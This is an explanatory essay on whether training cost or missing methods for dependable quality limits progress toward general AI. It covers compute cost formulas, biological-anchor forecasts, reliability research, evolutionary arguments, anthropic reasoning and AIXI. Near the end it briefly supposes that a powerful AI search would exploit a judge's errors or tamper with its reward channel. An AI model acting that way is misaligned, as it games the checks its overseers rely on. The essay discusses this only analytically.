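# Is the cost of training the limit on reaching general AI, or the lack of methods for quality?

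## What the two positions claim

General AI, or AGI (artificial general intelligence), is an AI system that matches skilled humans across nearly all cognitive work. Definitions differ, especially on how dependable such a system has to be. Researchers also disagree about what prevents present systems from reaching that goal. Some make the *cost claim*, that the main obstacle is a lack of money for enough computing, because developers already know a procedure that would reach general AI or could find one by searching. Others make the *methods claim*, that spending more on present procedures will not give dependable quality, because nobody has a method for ensuring it.

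The difference matters for forecasting AI. If money is the limit, a forecaster can work from chip prices and budgets, which follow fairly steady trends. If a method is missing, those trends give little guidance about when someone will find it.

### Training, running and the price of computing

Today's leading AI systems are neural networks. Each has a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, that determine how it turns an input into an output. In *training*, the network attempts an example, a program measures the error and adjusts the parameters slightly, and this process repeats many times. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, a 2021 summary for lay readers, Holden Karnofsky contrasts training with programming. A programmer supplies exact instructions, which the machine carries out quickly and reliably. Training needs no such instructions, but it requires a great many examples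 and the money to pay for the computing power to process them. *Running* the finished model, also called inference, takes computing power too but doesn't change the parameters. Training is a large expense for each model, and every request to the finished model adds a running cost.

Training has two main stages. In pre-training, a language model learns to predict the next piece of text across huge collections of writing. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a *verifier* scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. A verifier is any procedure that checks whether an output is correct, such as a test suite for code, a proof checker or a human reviewer. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) attributes the major capability gains of the preceding months to more computing for reinforcement learning. A larger budget pays for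 more attempts, but the model learns from them only where a usable verifier exists.

The unit for all this is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, roughly one addition or multiplication. A training run has a total in FLOP, and a chip has a speed in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, convert one into dollars like this:

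cost = FLOP ÷ (chip's peak FLOP/s × share of peak achieved × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

For a common Nvidia chip, they assume a peak of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s, a price of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour, and that pre-training achieves 15% to 35% of the peak. At 25% and $2, a run of 10^25 FLOP needs about 11 million chip-hours and costs about $22 million. The same run costs $12 million at 35% and $1.50, or $56 million at 15% and $3.00, so any dollar figure for a training run depends heavily on assumptions.

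It also covers only the final run, which produces the released model. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs took 9.6% of the roughly $5 billion that OpenAI spent on research and development computing in 2024. For two smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, the shares were 12.3% and 22.6%. The rest went to experiments, generating training data and models that were never released. These are shares of spending, not of FLOP, and experiments tend to use chips less efficiently. Still, much of the remaining money pays for finding out which methods work, so a company's accounts do not separate the cost of computing from the cost of methods as clearly as the two claims do.

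Computing budgets also cover running models. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). It spent $2.38 billion of that on serving customers and an estimated $5.93 billion or more on training, research and its own use of Claude.

### The cost claim

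The strongest form of the claim that training cost is the limit is based on evolution. Natural selection produced the human brain without a designer or a theory of intelligence, so a large enough search or training run should be able to produce something comparable. On this view, developers can build intelligence without understanding it, because they already have a procedure that keeps improving as it is scaled up.

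The best-known quantitative version is Ajeya Cotra's draft report of 2020 on "biological anchors", which estimates the computing needed from facts about brains and evolution. Her target is a "transformative" model, one whose copies would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. That is a near relative of general AI rather than the same thing. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, summarised her reasons for treating computing as the bottleneck. Researchers had proposed many of the successful techniques decades earlier, and these became competitive only once more computing was available. Fitted formulas called scaling laws also show regular returns to larger runs. Cotra then asks when somebody could afford the run, which amounts to asking when this inequality holds:

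money spent × FLOP per dollar × algorithmic efficiency ≥ FLOP required with 2020 methods

Algorithmic efficiency is the factor by which better methods have cut the computing needed for a fixed level of performance. All three terms on the left tend to grow. The substantive claim is that the number on the right is finite, however large. Karnofsky, working from Cotra's report, put the price of the most demanding version in 2021 at about a million trillion dollars, far more than the world's total wealth.

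Cotra and Karnofsky both qualify the claim. Cotra assigned a 10% probability to the case in which all her estimates are far too low. Karnofsky says the assumption that "computing power is the bottleneck" could fail, because somebody has to set up the trial and error so that the model gets a huge number of tries at the task that matters, and this may be prohibitively difficult.

### The methods claim

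The strongest opposing case is that training raises an average score on examples that somebody could collect and grade, but nothing in the procedure shows whether a particular answer to a new question is right. A programmer can check a program by inspecting its steps, whereas training produces no written steps to inspect. On this view, a training run a hundred times larger would raise the average but still not show whether a particular answer is right.

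Karnofsky reports that the objection he hears most often runs along these lines, that no amount of trial and error will teach a model to reason as humans do without fundamentally new approaches, and he points to Gary Marcus's criticism of the language model GPT-3 as an example. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, defend a more careful version. They separate *capability*, what a system can do as measured by its average success rate, from *reliability*, which they divide into four properties:

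- consistency: the system behaves the same way when someone repeats the task under the same conditions;
- robustness: it holds up when the wording of a request or the surrounding software changes;
- predictability: its stated confidence matches its chance of success;
- safety: its failures do limited harm.

They found that overall reliability improved only slightly over two years while capability rose fast, and concluded that reliability may need work "beyond capability scaling alone". This claim is weaker than saying that no amount of spending could produce reliability.

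Defenders of the cost claim can argue that reliability needs no method of its own, because a system that is right every time is also consistent every time, and enough capability will produce such a system. Rabanser and colleagues agree that perfect accuracy would bring consistency, but they call the point practically vacuous for anything less than perfect accuracy, since researchers keep writing harder tests as systems improve. Their reply seems fair about measurement, but it doesn't settle whether larger training runs would make a system perfectly accurate on the work people care about.

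Karnofsky answers the methods claim differently. He writes that some breakthroughs may be missing, but that the forecast fails only if they are more than scientists can manage in the coming decades, and a lot of money and talent is going into the field. This is a reasonable point about timing, but it gives up the strict cost claim, because the money now pays for the search for a method as well as for larger runs of a known one.

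### Three positions in between

Many people would take a position between these two claims. One such view is that a shortage of money can be made up with better methods, and a shortage of methods with more money. Cotra's inequality already has this form, since it multiplies spending by efficiency. So does the common measure *effective compute*, which is training computing multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since some reference year. Using it assumes that a tenfold better method and a tenfold larger budget are interchangeable. That may be roughly true for a fixed score on a fixed test, but it is false if a new method can do something the old one could not do at any budget. Substituting methods for money is also harder than the formula suggests. Epoch AI notes that a company short of computing may try to compete with richer rivals through better ideas, but finding out whether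 an algorithm still works at scale often takes a lot of computing.

Another view is that more computing can improve quality, but at too high a cost. *Injecting some numbers into the AGI debate* (2022) argues roughly this, saying that even with far larger models, the costs of training and perhaps of running them may be prohibitive for the reliability and generality that real deployment needs. It gives as reasons that long interactions go "off the rails" and that training cost grows with the square of model size, so a model ten times larger costs a hundred times more to train. As an invented example, suppose each halving of the error rate took ten times the computing. Cutting errors from 20% to 0.1%, a factor of 200, would take between seven and eight halvings, and so more than forty million times the computing.

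However, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found that among the tasks AI systems complete, the cost of running the AI relative to hiring a human does not rise with task length. It also found that progress at a fixed cost has been just as fast. Redwood notes a selection effect, since models fail far more of the long tasks and probably succeed on those that happen to be cheap. The finding is therefore evidence against the idea that recent progress came from ever more expensive runs, but weaker evidence about the cost of making AI succeed at long tasks nearly every time.

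The remaining view is that most of the progress toward general AI comes from computing power, but quality needs one ingredient that more chips cannot supply. The clearest candidate is a way to verify work that nobody knows how to grade. If it takes five years to learn whether a research plan is good, more chips do not shorten the wait. Unlike supporters of the full methods claim, people who hold this view expect larger training runs to be enough once the missing ingredient exists.

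### Raising one input alone

The five positions all differ on which input, training spending or methods for quality, would bring general AI nearer if it alone were increased. This is a better question than which input matters more, because progress so far has used both.

If computing became a thousand times cheaper tomorrow and methods stayed the same, the $22 million run above would cost $22,000, and the old budget would pay for 10^28 FLOP. Someone who holds the cost claim would expect general AI to be much closer, with fewer errors in every kind of work, including work that nobody can check automatically. Someone who holds the methods claim would expect higher test scores, cheaper services and more output, but also enough serious errors that people would still have to check that output. On the trading view, the price cut would be worth as much as a thousandfold gain in efficiency. On the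 view that quality is ruinously expensive, quality would improve but still fall short. With the invented numbers, a thousandfold increase in computing would halve the error rate three times, from 20% to 2.5%. If what is missing is a verifier, results would improve sharply where checking is easy and barely change elsewhere.

The cost claim is only that cheaper training would bring general AI nearer. A thousandfold price cut would reduce Karnofsky's figure of a million trillion dollars to a thousand trillion, which is still unaffordable, so the absence of general AI the following year would not refute the claim.

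In the reverse experiment, all budgets stay fixed and someone discovers a way to make models dependable. If the methods claim is right, models of the present size would then be fit to work without supervision. A defender of the cost claim would expect them to be dependable but still too small to do the hardest human tasks.

Computing and methods rarely change one at a time, which makes their effects hard to separate. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI used to increase training computing about a hundredfold with each numbered generation of its GPT models, but GPT-5 broke that pattern. An improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-5 therefore can't be attributed simply to a hundredfold increase in computing. If computing became cheaper, methods wouldn't stay the same for long either, because developers could afford more of the experiments they use to find better ones.

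### Why the answer depends on the definition

Two systems can each succeed on 80% of their attempts over a hundred tasks and still differ in reliability. A steady system solves the same eighty tasks every time and always fails the other twenty, while an erratic one has an 80% chance of success on every attempt at any task. If the user requires five successes in a row, the steady system manages it on eighty tasks and the erratic one on about thirty-three. A user can also learn which tasks to give the steady system, but has to check everything the erratic one does.

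Either might meet a definition of general AI that requires only average performance at the level of a typical adult, but neither meets one that requires unsupervised work across the whole range. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of a system that is right 90% of the time and fails unpredictably otherwise. It may be a useful assistant if a person reviews its output, but unacceptable if it works alone. Someone can therefore consistently believe that training cost is the limit on average performance and that a lack of methods for quality is the limit on unsupervised work.

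Published definitions differ in this way. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as matching the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and scores systems on ten equally weighted abilities taken from human intelligence testing. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 57%, where 100% would be AGI. Both scored zero on storing new long-term memories, apparently because a method is missing, but two models are too few to rule out that a larger training run would have produced the ability. The score partly reflects dependability, because another of the ten abilities includes avoiding invented facts. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues add that the score does not directly predict automation.

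Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, used several families of definition to test the claim that current systems are already AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim passed under performance-based definitions but failed under those based on human intelligence tests, graded levels of capability, and how efficiently a system learns new skills. It could not be settled under economic definitions without evidence that AI was replacing labour. The study's evidence dates from 2024 and 2025 and a single author did all the scoring, so the individual verdicts deserve less weight than the variation among them.

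Some definitions nearly settle the dispute by themselves. *High-level machine intelligence*, a term from expert surveys, requires unaided machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, so the price of running a model is part of the goal. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that no finite resources could produce a system that meets the definition by Morris and colleagues, which combines broad generality with high performance. If that is right, cost is the limit almost by definition. The paper prefers to measure how fast a system adapts to new tasks. Under that measure, a system that needs a vast training run for each new skill scores badly however well it eventually performs, and cheaper computing helps only if it also makes the system learn faster.

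## The argument from evolution

The evolutionary argument that training cost is the limit on reaching general AI is decades older than today's language models, and the people who developed it did not agree that money was the limit.

### From flight to intelligence

The robotics researcher Hans Moravec gave an early version of this argument in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1976). He reasoned that if a device is too difficult for human technology to build, we shouldn't expect to find it in biology either, so designing something as good as a naturally evolved thing can't be impossibly hard. He compared intelligence with heavier-than-air flight, which birds, bats and insects showed was possible long before people managed it.

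Moravec also used the comparison to explain why computing power matters. Flight is very difficult with a weak engine, but with a strong enough one even a roof shingle will fly, and designers can refine the aerodynamics once they have something in the air. He thought AI still lacked the power it needed, because computers were a hundred thousand to a million times too slow to match the human nervous system at tasks such as seeing. Researchers already knew brute-force solutions to most AI problems, he wrote, but couldn't run them on their machines. *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004) describes his 1974 estimate that an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme would supply a trillion operations per second in about ten years, for a few billion dollars, and that the machine would be "a platform to evolve the algorithms".

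This is an early form of the cost claim, and a reply making the methods claim appeared almost at once. *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976) responds to an earlier version of the essay. The file has the initials JMC, so the writer was presumably John McCarthy, Moravec's adviser. He called the statement about known brute-force solutions "simply false", and doubted that the ideas of the time would guarantee human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power. He allowed that the shortest path might include Moravec's millionfold increase. By Moravec's account, McCarthy thought existing computers were fast enough and the field was waiting for theoretical breakthroughs, which he jokingly put at two Newtons and three Einsteins.

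The Nvidia chip in Denain and Wu's cost formula can perform nearly 10^15 operations per second at its peak, for roughly $2 an hour. That is about a thousand times Moravec's figure of a trillion, and ten times his later estimate of 100 trillion for a whole brain. The fact that general AI did not arrive with this chip counts against the idea that only fast hardware was missing. It doesn't refute the argument from evolution, because Moravec was estimating the computing needed to *run* something like a brain, and searching for the right program to run may take vastly more.

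The philosopher David Chalmers later reduced the argument to two premises in *The Singularity* (2010). The first is that evolution produced human-level intelligence. The second is that if evolution could do that, then people can produce AI before long, by which he means within centuries. He argues for the second premise on the grounds that evolution worked without foresight, so people, who can plan, should be able to do the same thing much faster.

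Chalmers notes that one could resist the argument by holding that evolution needed an enormously complex history that nobody could duplicate, some non-mechanical help, or an enormous amount of luck. He answers by adding "mechanically and nonmiraculously" to both premises, which makes the second easier to accept and moves the doubts to the first. The objection about luck remains, because a mechanical process can succeed by luck. Chalmers accepts the argument from evolution but rejects the cost claim. In the same article, he writes that the biggest bottleneck is "software, not hardware", because nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms.

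### Two versions with different limits

Neither Moravec's argument nor Chalmers's settles whether engineers would copy evolution's method or find their own. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, turned these two possibilities into separate arguments. Both begin with the same premises:

- Evolution produced human intelligence.
- If so, producing it was "non-hard" for evolution, meaning roughly that it did not take extraordinary luck.

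The *argument from problem difficulty* continues:

- If it was non-hard for evolution, it is not extremely difficult for engineers.
- If it is not extremely difficult for engineers, they will probably do it before too long.

The *argument from evolutionary algorithms* replaces those last two premises with one:

- Before long, computers will be fast enough to repeat, on a human timescale, as much search as natural selection carried out on the way to human intelligence.

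An evolutionary algorithm, also called a genetic algorithm, is a program that keeps a population of candidate solutions, varies them at random, scores each one with a *fitness function*, and builds the next population from the best.

The problem-difficulty version has no premise about money. Its weak point is the inference from what evolution did to what engineers can do, and Shulman and Bostrom warn that support for this step has to come from outside the argument. Somebody who is optimistic enough about engineers doesn't need evolution as evidence. In slides for a talk, *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, Shulman makes the more modest claim that evolution sets an upper bound on difficulty, and that intelligent designers should usually find the problem much easier, as they did with fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission. How much easier depends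 on their ideas, so a supporter of the methods claim could accept this version in full and still say that the ideas are missing.

Only the version of the argument that uses evolutionary algorithms makes cost the limit. Anyone who accepts its first two premises already has a method (vary, score, keep the best) and only has to run it for long enough. Cotra's evolution-based estimate, which Karnofsky priced at about a million trillion dollars, belongs to this version. Shulman and Bostrom doubted this version, judging that a straightforward simulation of evolution would stay out of reach even after another century of Moore's law, the long-running growth in computer performance. The argument therefore depends on how much of the evolutionary process engineers could skip.

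### How wasteful natural selection was

Natural selection counts as a weak search for intelligence because so few of its trials contributed to it. Shulman and Bostrom give several reasons. Selection favours whatever leaves more descendants, and a cleverer brain often doesn't, because it uses more energy and takes longer to mature. Where most animals die young, they have little time to benefit from learning. A mutation that improves intelligence may then spread slowly or disappear, which delays any later improvement that depends on it.

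Much of the selection also went into traits unrelated to intelligence, such as immune defenses against parasites that kept evolving in response. An earlier and perhaps larger share went into the chemistry that powers cells, which an engineer can replace with electricity from a socket. Mutations that have killed every previous carrier keep occurring because natural selection keeps no record of past failures. Populations also get stuck in local optima, where any small change makes a design worse even though larger changes could produce a much better one.

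An engineer could avoid a lot of this waste. Shulman and Bostrom wrote that the saving might be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude (factors of ten), but they could not say which. The top of that range is 10^20 times the bottom, so we can't work out the cost of a better search just from knowing that natural selection is wasteful. The savings would come from decisions about what to score, what to reuse and when to start again somewhere else, which are improvements in method. The only version of the argument in which money is the limit depends on such improvements to make the search affordable for anyone.

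Natural selection also went beyond simple brute force. Moravec points out that species that adapt faster have an advantage, so evolution produced ways of speeding itself up, including sex and the modular structure of DNA. He adds that a search needs far fewer trials if the design is built in stages. Suppose a device has 20 parts, each with ten possible forms. Testing every combination takes 10^20 trials. If a designer can split the device into four assemblies of five parts and perfect each one separately, each assembly takes 10^5 trials, for a total of 400,000, plus the work of fitting them together. But this works only if there is a useful test for a half-finished design. In nature there was one, since every intermediate form had to survive.

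### Why human evolution is weak evidence that intelligence is easy to evolve

Both versions of the argument assume that intelligence was not hard to evolve. Shulman and Bostrom compare two scenarios to explain why the fact that it evolved on Earth is weaker evidence for this than it looks. In *Non-hard Intelligence*, a smooth path of small improvements leads from primitive nervous systems to human brains, and human-level intelligence evolves on most planets with life. In *Hard Intelligence*, workable designs are rare and no smooth path leads to them, so human-level intelligence evolves on only one in 10^1000 planets with life.

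Whether intelligence is easy or hard to evolve, everybody who can ask the question lives on a planet where it evolved. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because observers can only find themselves in places where observers evolved. Shulman's slides contrast intelligence with sonar. The existence of bats is good evidence that sonar isn't extremely hard to evolve, because if it were, people would probably not find bats using it. But people would find that intelligence had evolved on their planet however hard it was to evolve.

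If intelligence evolves only by extreme luck, on one planet out of a vast number, then reproducing its evolution would cost more. Simulating the history of one planet would probably produce no intelligence, and a developer would have to pay for the simulations that failed as well as the one that succeeded.

### The same evidence under two assumptions

Philosophers disagree about how to correct for this bias, and the two main proposals give very different answers. Suppose, for example, that a billion planets have life. On the easy hypothesis, one in ten produces a civilisation, which gives 100 million civilisations. On the hard hypothesis, one in a million does, which gives 1,000. Suppose also that all civilisations have the same population, and that a person thinks the two hypotheses equally likely before considering any evidence.

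Under the *Self-Sampling Assumption* (SSA), people should reason as if they were picked at random from all the observers in their reference class, the group they compare themselves with. If that group is all members of evolved civilisations, every observer in it finds that intelligence evolved on their planet, whichever hypothesis is true. Finding the same thing on Earth therefore leaves the probability of each hypothesis at 50%.

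The *Self-Indication Assumption* (SIA) adds that people should take their own existence as evidence for hypotheses on which more observers exist. The easy hypothesis has 100,000 times as many observers, so it becomes 100,000 times as likely as the hard one. SIA cancels the selection effect. In this example, people would get the same ratio if they ignored the effect and treated Earth as a random planet with life, since one in ten is 100,000 times one in a million.

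Under SIA, biological evidence can also do little to change the answer. If fossils and genetics favoured the hard hypothesis by 1,000 to 1, a person using SSA would think it 99.9% likely, while one using SIA would still favour the easy hypothesis by 100 to 1. With odds of one in 10^1000, no realistic evidence could outweigh SIA's correction.

Shulman motivates SIA with a lottery. A radio station tosses a coin and telephones one random number from the directory if it lands heads, or a hundred if it lands tails. Someone who gets a call should think tails far more likely. The comparison is imperfect, because people who don't get a call can still notice that the phone hasn't rung, unlike people who never exist. Shulman and Bostrom also acknowledge that, under SIA, anyone who gives even a small probability to a universe with infinitely many observers like themselves must become certain that they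 live in one. This consequence is strange enough that it seems better not to defend the premise about AI with SIA alone.

### Octopuses, crows and elephants

Under SSA, the details of evolutionary history do matter, and the useful ones are those that observers might not have found. People were bound to find intelligence among their own ancestors, but not clever animals on distant branches of the tree of life.

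Intelligent behavior appears in animals whose lines separated from ours long ago. According to Shulman and Bostrom, the last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with an extremely primitive nervous system. The line leading to crows separated from the human line about 300 million years ago, and the line leading to elephants about 100 million years ago. Octopuses use tools and remember, and a crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Moravec describes domesticated elephants that stuffed mud into the bells their owners had hung on them so they could steal bananas at night.

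To continue the invented example, suppose such animals appear on 90% of planets with civilisations if intelligence is easy to evolve, and on 30% if it is hard. Finding them on Earth makes the easy hypothesis three times as likely as the hard one, so a person using SSA raises their probability for it from 50% to 75%. This is useful evidence, but it depends on percentages nobody has measured.

Shulman's slides give three explanations for the clever animals. First, human-level intelligence may be relatively easy to evolve. Second, there may be one very hard step between crows or chimpanzees and humans. The forum post *Computation complexity of AGI design* describes a possible step of this kind, in which ordinary selection improves an easy part of the mind and a hard part, containing most of the complexity, appears by luck. Third, the luck may have come early, if the wormlike ancestor happened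 to have a nervous system that later evolution could easily extend. According to Shulman and Bostrom, nervous systems evolved only once, so we can't use the animals to rule this out.

The fact that no other species has reached human-level intelligence is poor evidence about whether it is easy or hard to evolve. Shulman and Bostrom point out that the first species to get there may prevent any others from doing so, as humans did by driving other hominids extinct and taking over the niche.

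### What the timing shows

Another clue is how late humans appeared. Earth is about 4.5 billion years old and may stay habitable for roughly another billion, so humans arrived about four-fifths of the way through the planet's life up to that point. The physicist Brandon Carter argued in 1983 that if intelligence were very easy to evolve, it should have appeared much earlier. He concluded that it depended on a few *hard steps*, changes so improbable that each would on average take longer than the planet's habitable life.

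Shulman and Bostrom explain the statistics with an example from the economist Robin Hanson. Somebody has one hour to pick a series of locks by trial and error, and outsiders hear only about the successes. In those cases, the easy locks open quickly, and each hard lock takes a similar share of the hour, whether it would normally take ten hours or a million years, because slower attempts run out of time and go unreported. The time left at the end is also similar to the time spent on each hard lock.

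Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, gives the formula for planets where all the steps happen:

average time of step *m* = *m* × habitable lifetime ÷ (*n* + 1)

Here *n* is the number of hard steps. If humans are the last step and came four-fifths of the way through Earth's habitable period, then *n* ÷ (*n* + 1) = 0.8, which gives four hard steps. The estimate is loose, because the times vary widely around their averages. Among successful planets, the share that finish at least as early as Earth did is 0.8 raised to the power *n*. That is 21% for seven steps, about 1% for twenty and roughly two in ten billion for a hundred. The timing makes a long series of hard steps very unlikely, but it gives almost no information about how hard each step was. Four steps with odds of one in 10^250 each would give the 10^1000 figure of Hard Intelligence and fit the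 timing as well as four easier steps would.

When the improbable evolutionary steps occurred matters more for AI. Shulman and Bostrom calculate that very probably no more than one occurred in the six million years since humans and chimpanzees separated. Steps long before that may be irrelevant, because engineers who already have computers do not need to reinvent the cell. But a single late step would defeat the argument if it produced human reasoning.

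Biologists and earth scientists have since questioned the model itself. In *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*, Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025) compared eight published lists of candidate hard steps, all of which include the origin of life and *Homo sapiens*. They propose that there may have been no hard steps. On their account, humans came late because the planet's surface was unfit for them until late in Earth's history, and each major change in life followed once conditions such as the supply of oxygen allowed it. They offer this as a testable alternative and say that they have not falsified Carter's model.

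Watson keeps the hard steps but adds the long delays between a biological change and its effect on the planet. For example, there are signs of oxygen-producing photosynthesis from as early as 2.9 billion years ago, but oxygen did not build up in the atmosphere until about 2.45 billion years ago. With these delays, he finds two or three hard steps on the way to humans. The candidates he examines most closely are oxygen-producing photosynthesis and the complex cells from which animals and plants developed. An engineer can skip both, so for AI the disagreement matters mainly because of what it implies about the final step to humans. If Mills and colleagues are right, the late arrival of humans is no reason to think this step was improbable.

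Shulman and Bostrom concluded that the selection effect weakens the argument without destroying it. SIA strongly supports the non-hard premise, while SSA gives "a mixed picture and perhaps moderate support". Chalmers, in *The Singularity: A Reply*, broadly agreed, but gave the argument from evolution "a secondary role", behind the argument that scientists could copy a human brain in software. That seems right, because evolution gives some reason to think that general AI is within reach of a search, but doesn't show that as much search as took place on Earth would be enough.

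### Did the genome supply the ideas?

A different objection is that, by the time brains appeared, evolution was guided by two things that a brute-force search on a computer would start without. One was a genome structured so that small changes tend to produce workable animals, and the other was an ecology of rivals and prey that grew more demanding as animals grew cleverer.

Shulman and Bostrom attribute part of this objection to the computer scientist Eric Baum, who argued that the organisation of the genome is itself a valuable representation for evolution to work on. Baum estimated very roughly that between 10^30 and 10^40 creatures have ever lived. DNA has four letters, so even if 10^40 creatures had each tested a different sequence, they could have covered all possible sequences only up to a length of about 66 letters. Evolution must therefore have relied on structure that made good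 designs easier to find.

Evolution found this structure too, as one reply points out, so it did not come from outside the process. But an estimate of the computation evolution used should then include the search for that structure, and an estimate that starts with the first nervous systems leaves some of it out. Shulman and Bostrom also note that Baum considered only one planet. If there were many, finding the useful structure may itself have been luck.

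The better reply is that engineers don't start from nothing either. They have mathematics, working computers, decades of earlier algorithms and animal brains to study. They also don't have to repeat the history of evolution. Chalmers answers a similar objection about complexity by saying that artificial evolution needs to resemble the original only in the ways that matter, and could reach intelligence by a very different route.

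Center on Long-Term Risk's *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* describes a sceptic who objects that birds took billions of generations of billions of individuals to evolve, so people might have to evolve flying machines in the same way, adjusting the blueprints after each generation of crashes. Engineers never had to do this. But this precedent supports the argument from problem difficulty much more than the cost claim. If human ideas can replace what evolution stored in the genome, developers may have to pay for an enormous search only when they lack the right ideas.

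### The free evaluator

The aircraft builders also had an easy and clear test, which was whether the machine stayed in the air. Any search needs a way to tell better candidates from worse ones. Natural selection provided one, because organisms that failed to survive and reproduce left no descendants. Nobody had to build the world they lived in, decide what counted as success or check the results.

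An engineer trying to repeat evolution has to supply the fitness function and the environment. Shulman and Bostrom note that evaluating the fitness function typically takes more computation than any other part of an evolutionary algorithm. A sceptic could insist that general intelligence will evolve only in a world much like the one our ancestors lived in. Simulating such a world in full physical detail would take far more computing power than anyone could obtain. Robots competing in the real world would need no simulation, but they would be limited to the speed of ordinary physics, so repeating important stages of evolution might take millions of years, however fast their chips were.

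Shulman and Bostrom reply that the best environment for evolving intelligence is unlikely to be a copy of nature. An artificial one could reward abstract reasoning directly, ignore fast reflexes and sharp eyesight, and offer a smooth series of harder and harder tests. Candidates could prove theorems or play simple games, which takes far less computing than a lifetime in a simulated forest. Chalmers replies to critics who say that intelligence depends on a body and a culture that engineers can build those in too, though simulating them may take more resources.

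The artificial environment is a good answer to the objection about cost, but it still requires a method for judging quality, because somebody has to write a test that general intelligence passes and superficial imitations fail. Natural selection never needed such a test, because survival, even by some odd trick, was not a stand-in for anything else. A test score is a stand-in, so a program that gets a high score by some odd trick may have none of the ability the test was supposed to measure.

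The success of a search for intelligence depends heavily on the test used to recognize it, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that one candidate in a billion is truly intelligent and always passes the test, but that 1% of the others also pass by mistake. A search through a trillion candidates finds 1,000 intelligent ones, along with about 10 billion false passes. Spending a thousand times as much finds a million intelligent ones, along with about 10 trillion false passes. The proportion is the same, so the developer is no better able to pick out an intelligent one.

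A defender of the cost claim can answer that more computing also allows retesting, which removes false passes when the test's mistakes are independent. Five rounds of testing would then cut the false passes in the original search from 10 billion to about 100, and most of the remaining candidates would be intelligent. But retesting doesn't remove candidates that pass by using a loophole in the test, because they will pass every time. Someone has to notice the loophole and design a better test to close it.

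This hardly matters for mathematical proofs, because a proof checker can evaluate them with very little computing. But if the only quick test of a plan is whether it looks good to a judge, a search will find plans that look good to that judge, and more computing will find plans that look even better, whether or not they would work.

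## How much computing would be enough

One way to separate cost from method is to ask what would still be missing if computing were free and unlimited. Researchers have studied that case as well as finite ones, and their estimates of the computing needed for general AI range from an infinite amount to less than OpenAI used for GPT-4.

### A rule for unlimited computing

Marcus Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* describes AIXI, an agent that would act as well as possible in almost any surroundings if it had unlimited computing. AIXI repeatedly takes an action, then receives an observation and a reward (a number that measures how well it is doing). It starts with no knowledge of its surroundings, so it considers every computer program that could be producing what it observes. A program ℓ bits long gets a weight of 2^−ℓ. Each extra bit halves the weight, so simpler explanations count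 for more.

*One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) remarks that the whole rule fits on a single line. With some notation left out, it is:

a_k = arg max Σ … max Σ (r_k + … + r_m) × Σ_q 2^(−ℓ(q))

Here *k* is the present step and *m* is the last step that counts. The formula is easiest to read from the right. The final sum adds up the weights of all the programs *q* that would produce a given series of observations and rewards in response to a given series of actions. AIXI multiplies that sum by the total reward in the series, r_k to r_m. Each of the other sums covers every observation and reward that could follow an action, and each "max" picks the best action at that point.

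Suppose that only two programs fit everything AIXI has observed, and that only the next step counts. The first program is 10 bits long and gives a reward of 1 for going left and nothing for going right. The second is 13 bits long and gives 5 for going right and nothing for going left. The first program has 2^3 = 8 times the weight of the second, so going left is worth 8 × 1 = 8, going right is worth 1 × 5 = 5, and AIXI goes left. If the second program gave 10 for going right, AIXI would go right.

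According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), AIXI earns the highest possible reward on average across all computable environments, with simpler ones weighted more heavily. This result assumes that a computer could in principle simulate the environment, that simpler environments are more likely before any evidence comes in, and that somebody has decided how far ahead rewards count. An agent specialized for one environment could still beat AIXI there.

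However, no finite budget is enough to run AIXI. As *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) points out, it would have to look through an infinite number of possible environments. There is also no general way to tell whether a program will produce an output or run forever, so a computer could never finish working out the weights.

Hutter therefore designed a limited version called AIXItl, which considers only programs that are at most *l* bits long and take at most *t* steps to choose an action. By his measure, it is more intelligent than any other agent within those limits, and its computing time is on the order of *t* × 2^*l*. His original paper, *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, gives the example of chess, where AIXItl would outplay any brute-force strategy that takes time *t* but would need 2^*l* times as long.

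That factor grows very fast with program length. For programs of 1,000 bits (about 125 typed characters), it is roughly 10^301. For programs with as much information as the human genome, about six billion bits, it has 1.8 billion digits.

The claim that cost is the limit is therefore true in a literal sense. If some program of a given length and speed has general intelligence, AIXItl would do at least as well by Hutter's measure, and the only obstacle is the computing needed for the search. But that amount is too large to base a forecast on, so the claim is useful only if there is a procedure that needs far less computing.

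### What free computing leaves unsolved

Even an unlimited computer wouldn't supply the rewards. They are an input to Hutter's rule, so someone has to build the system that provides them. This is easy for chess, where a win can count as 1 and a loss as 0. For a research plan, the reward would have to come from a judge, and AIXI would exploit the judge's mistakes, as any powerful search would. It might also tamper with the device that sends the reward.

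In *MIRI's Approach*, Nate Soares turns this kind of question into a general method for choosing research problems. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies how to make advanced AI safe, asks what researchers would still be unable to solve "even if the challenge were far simpler", for instance if they had lots of computing power and only very simple goals.

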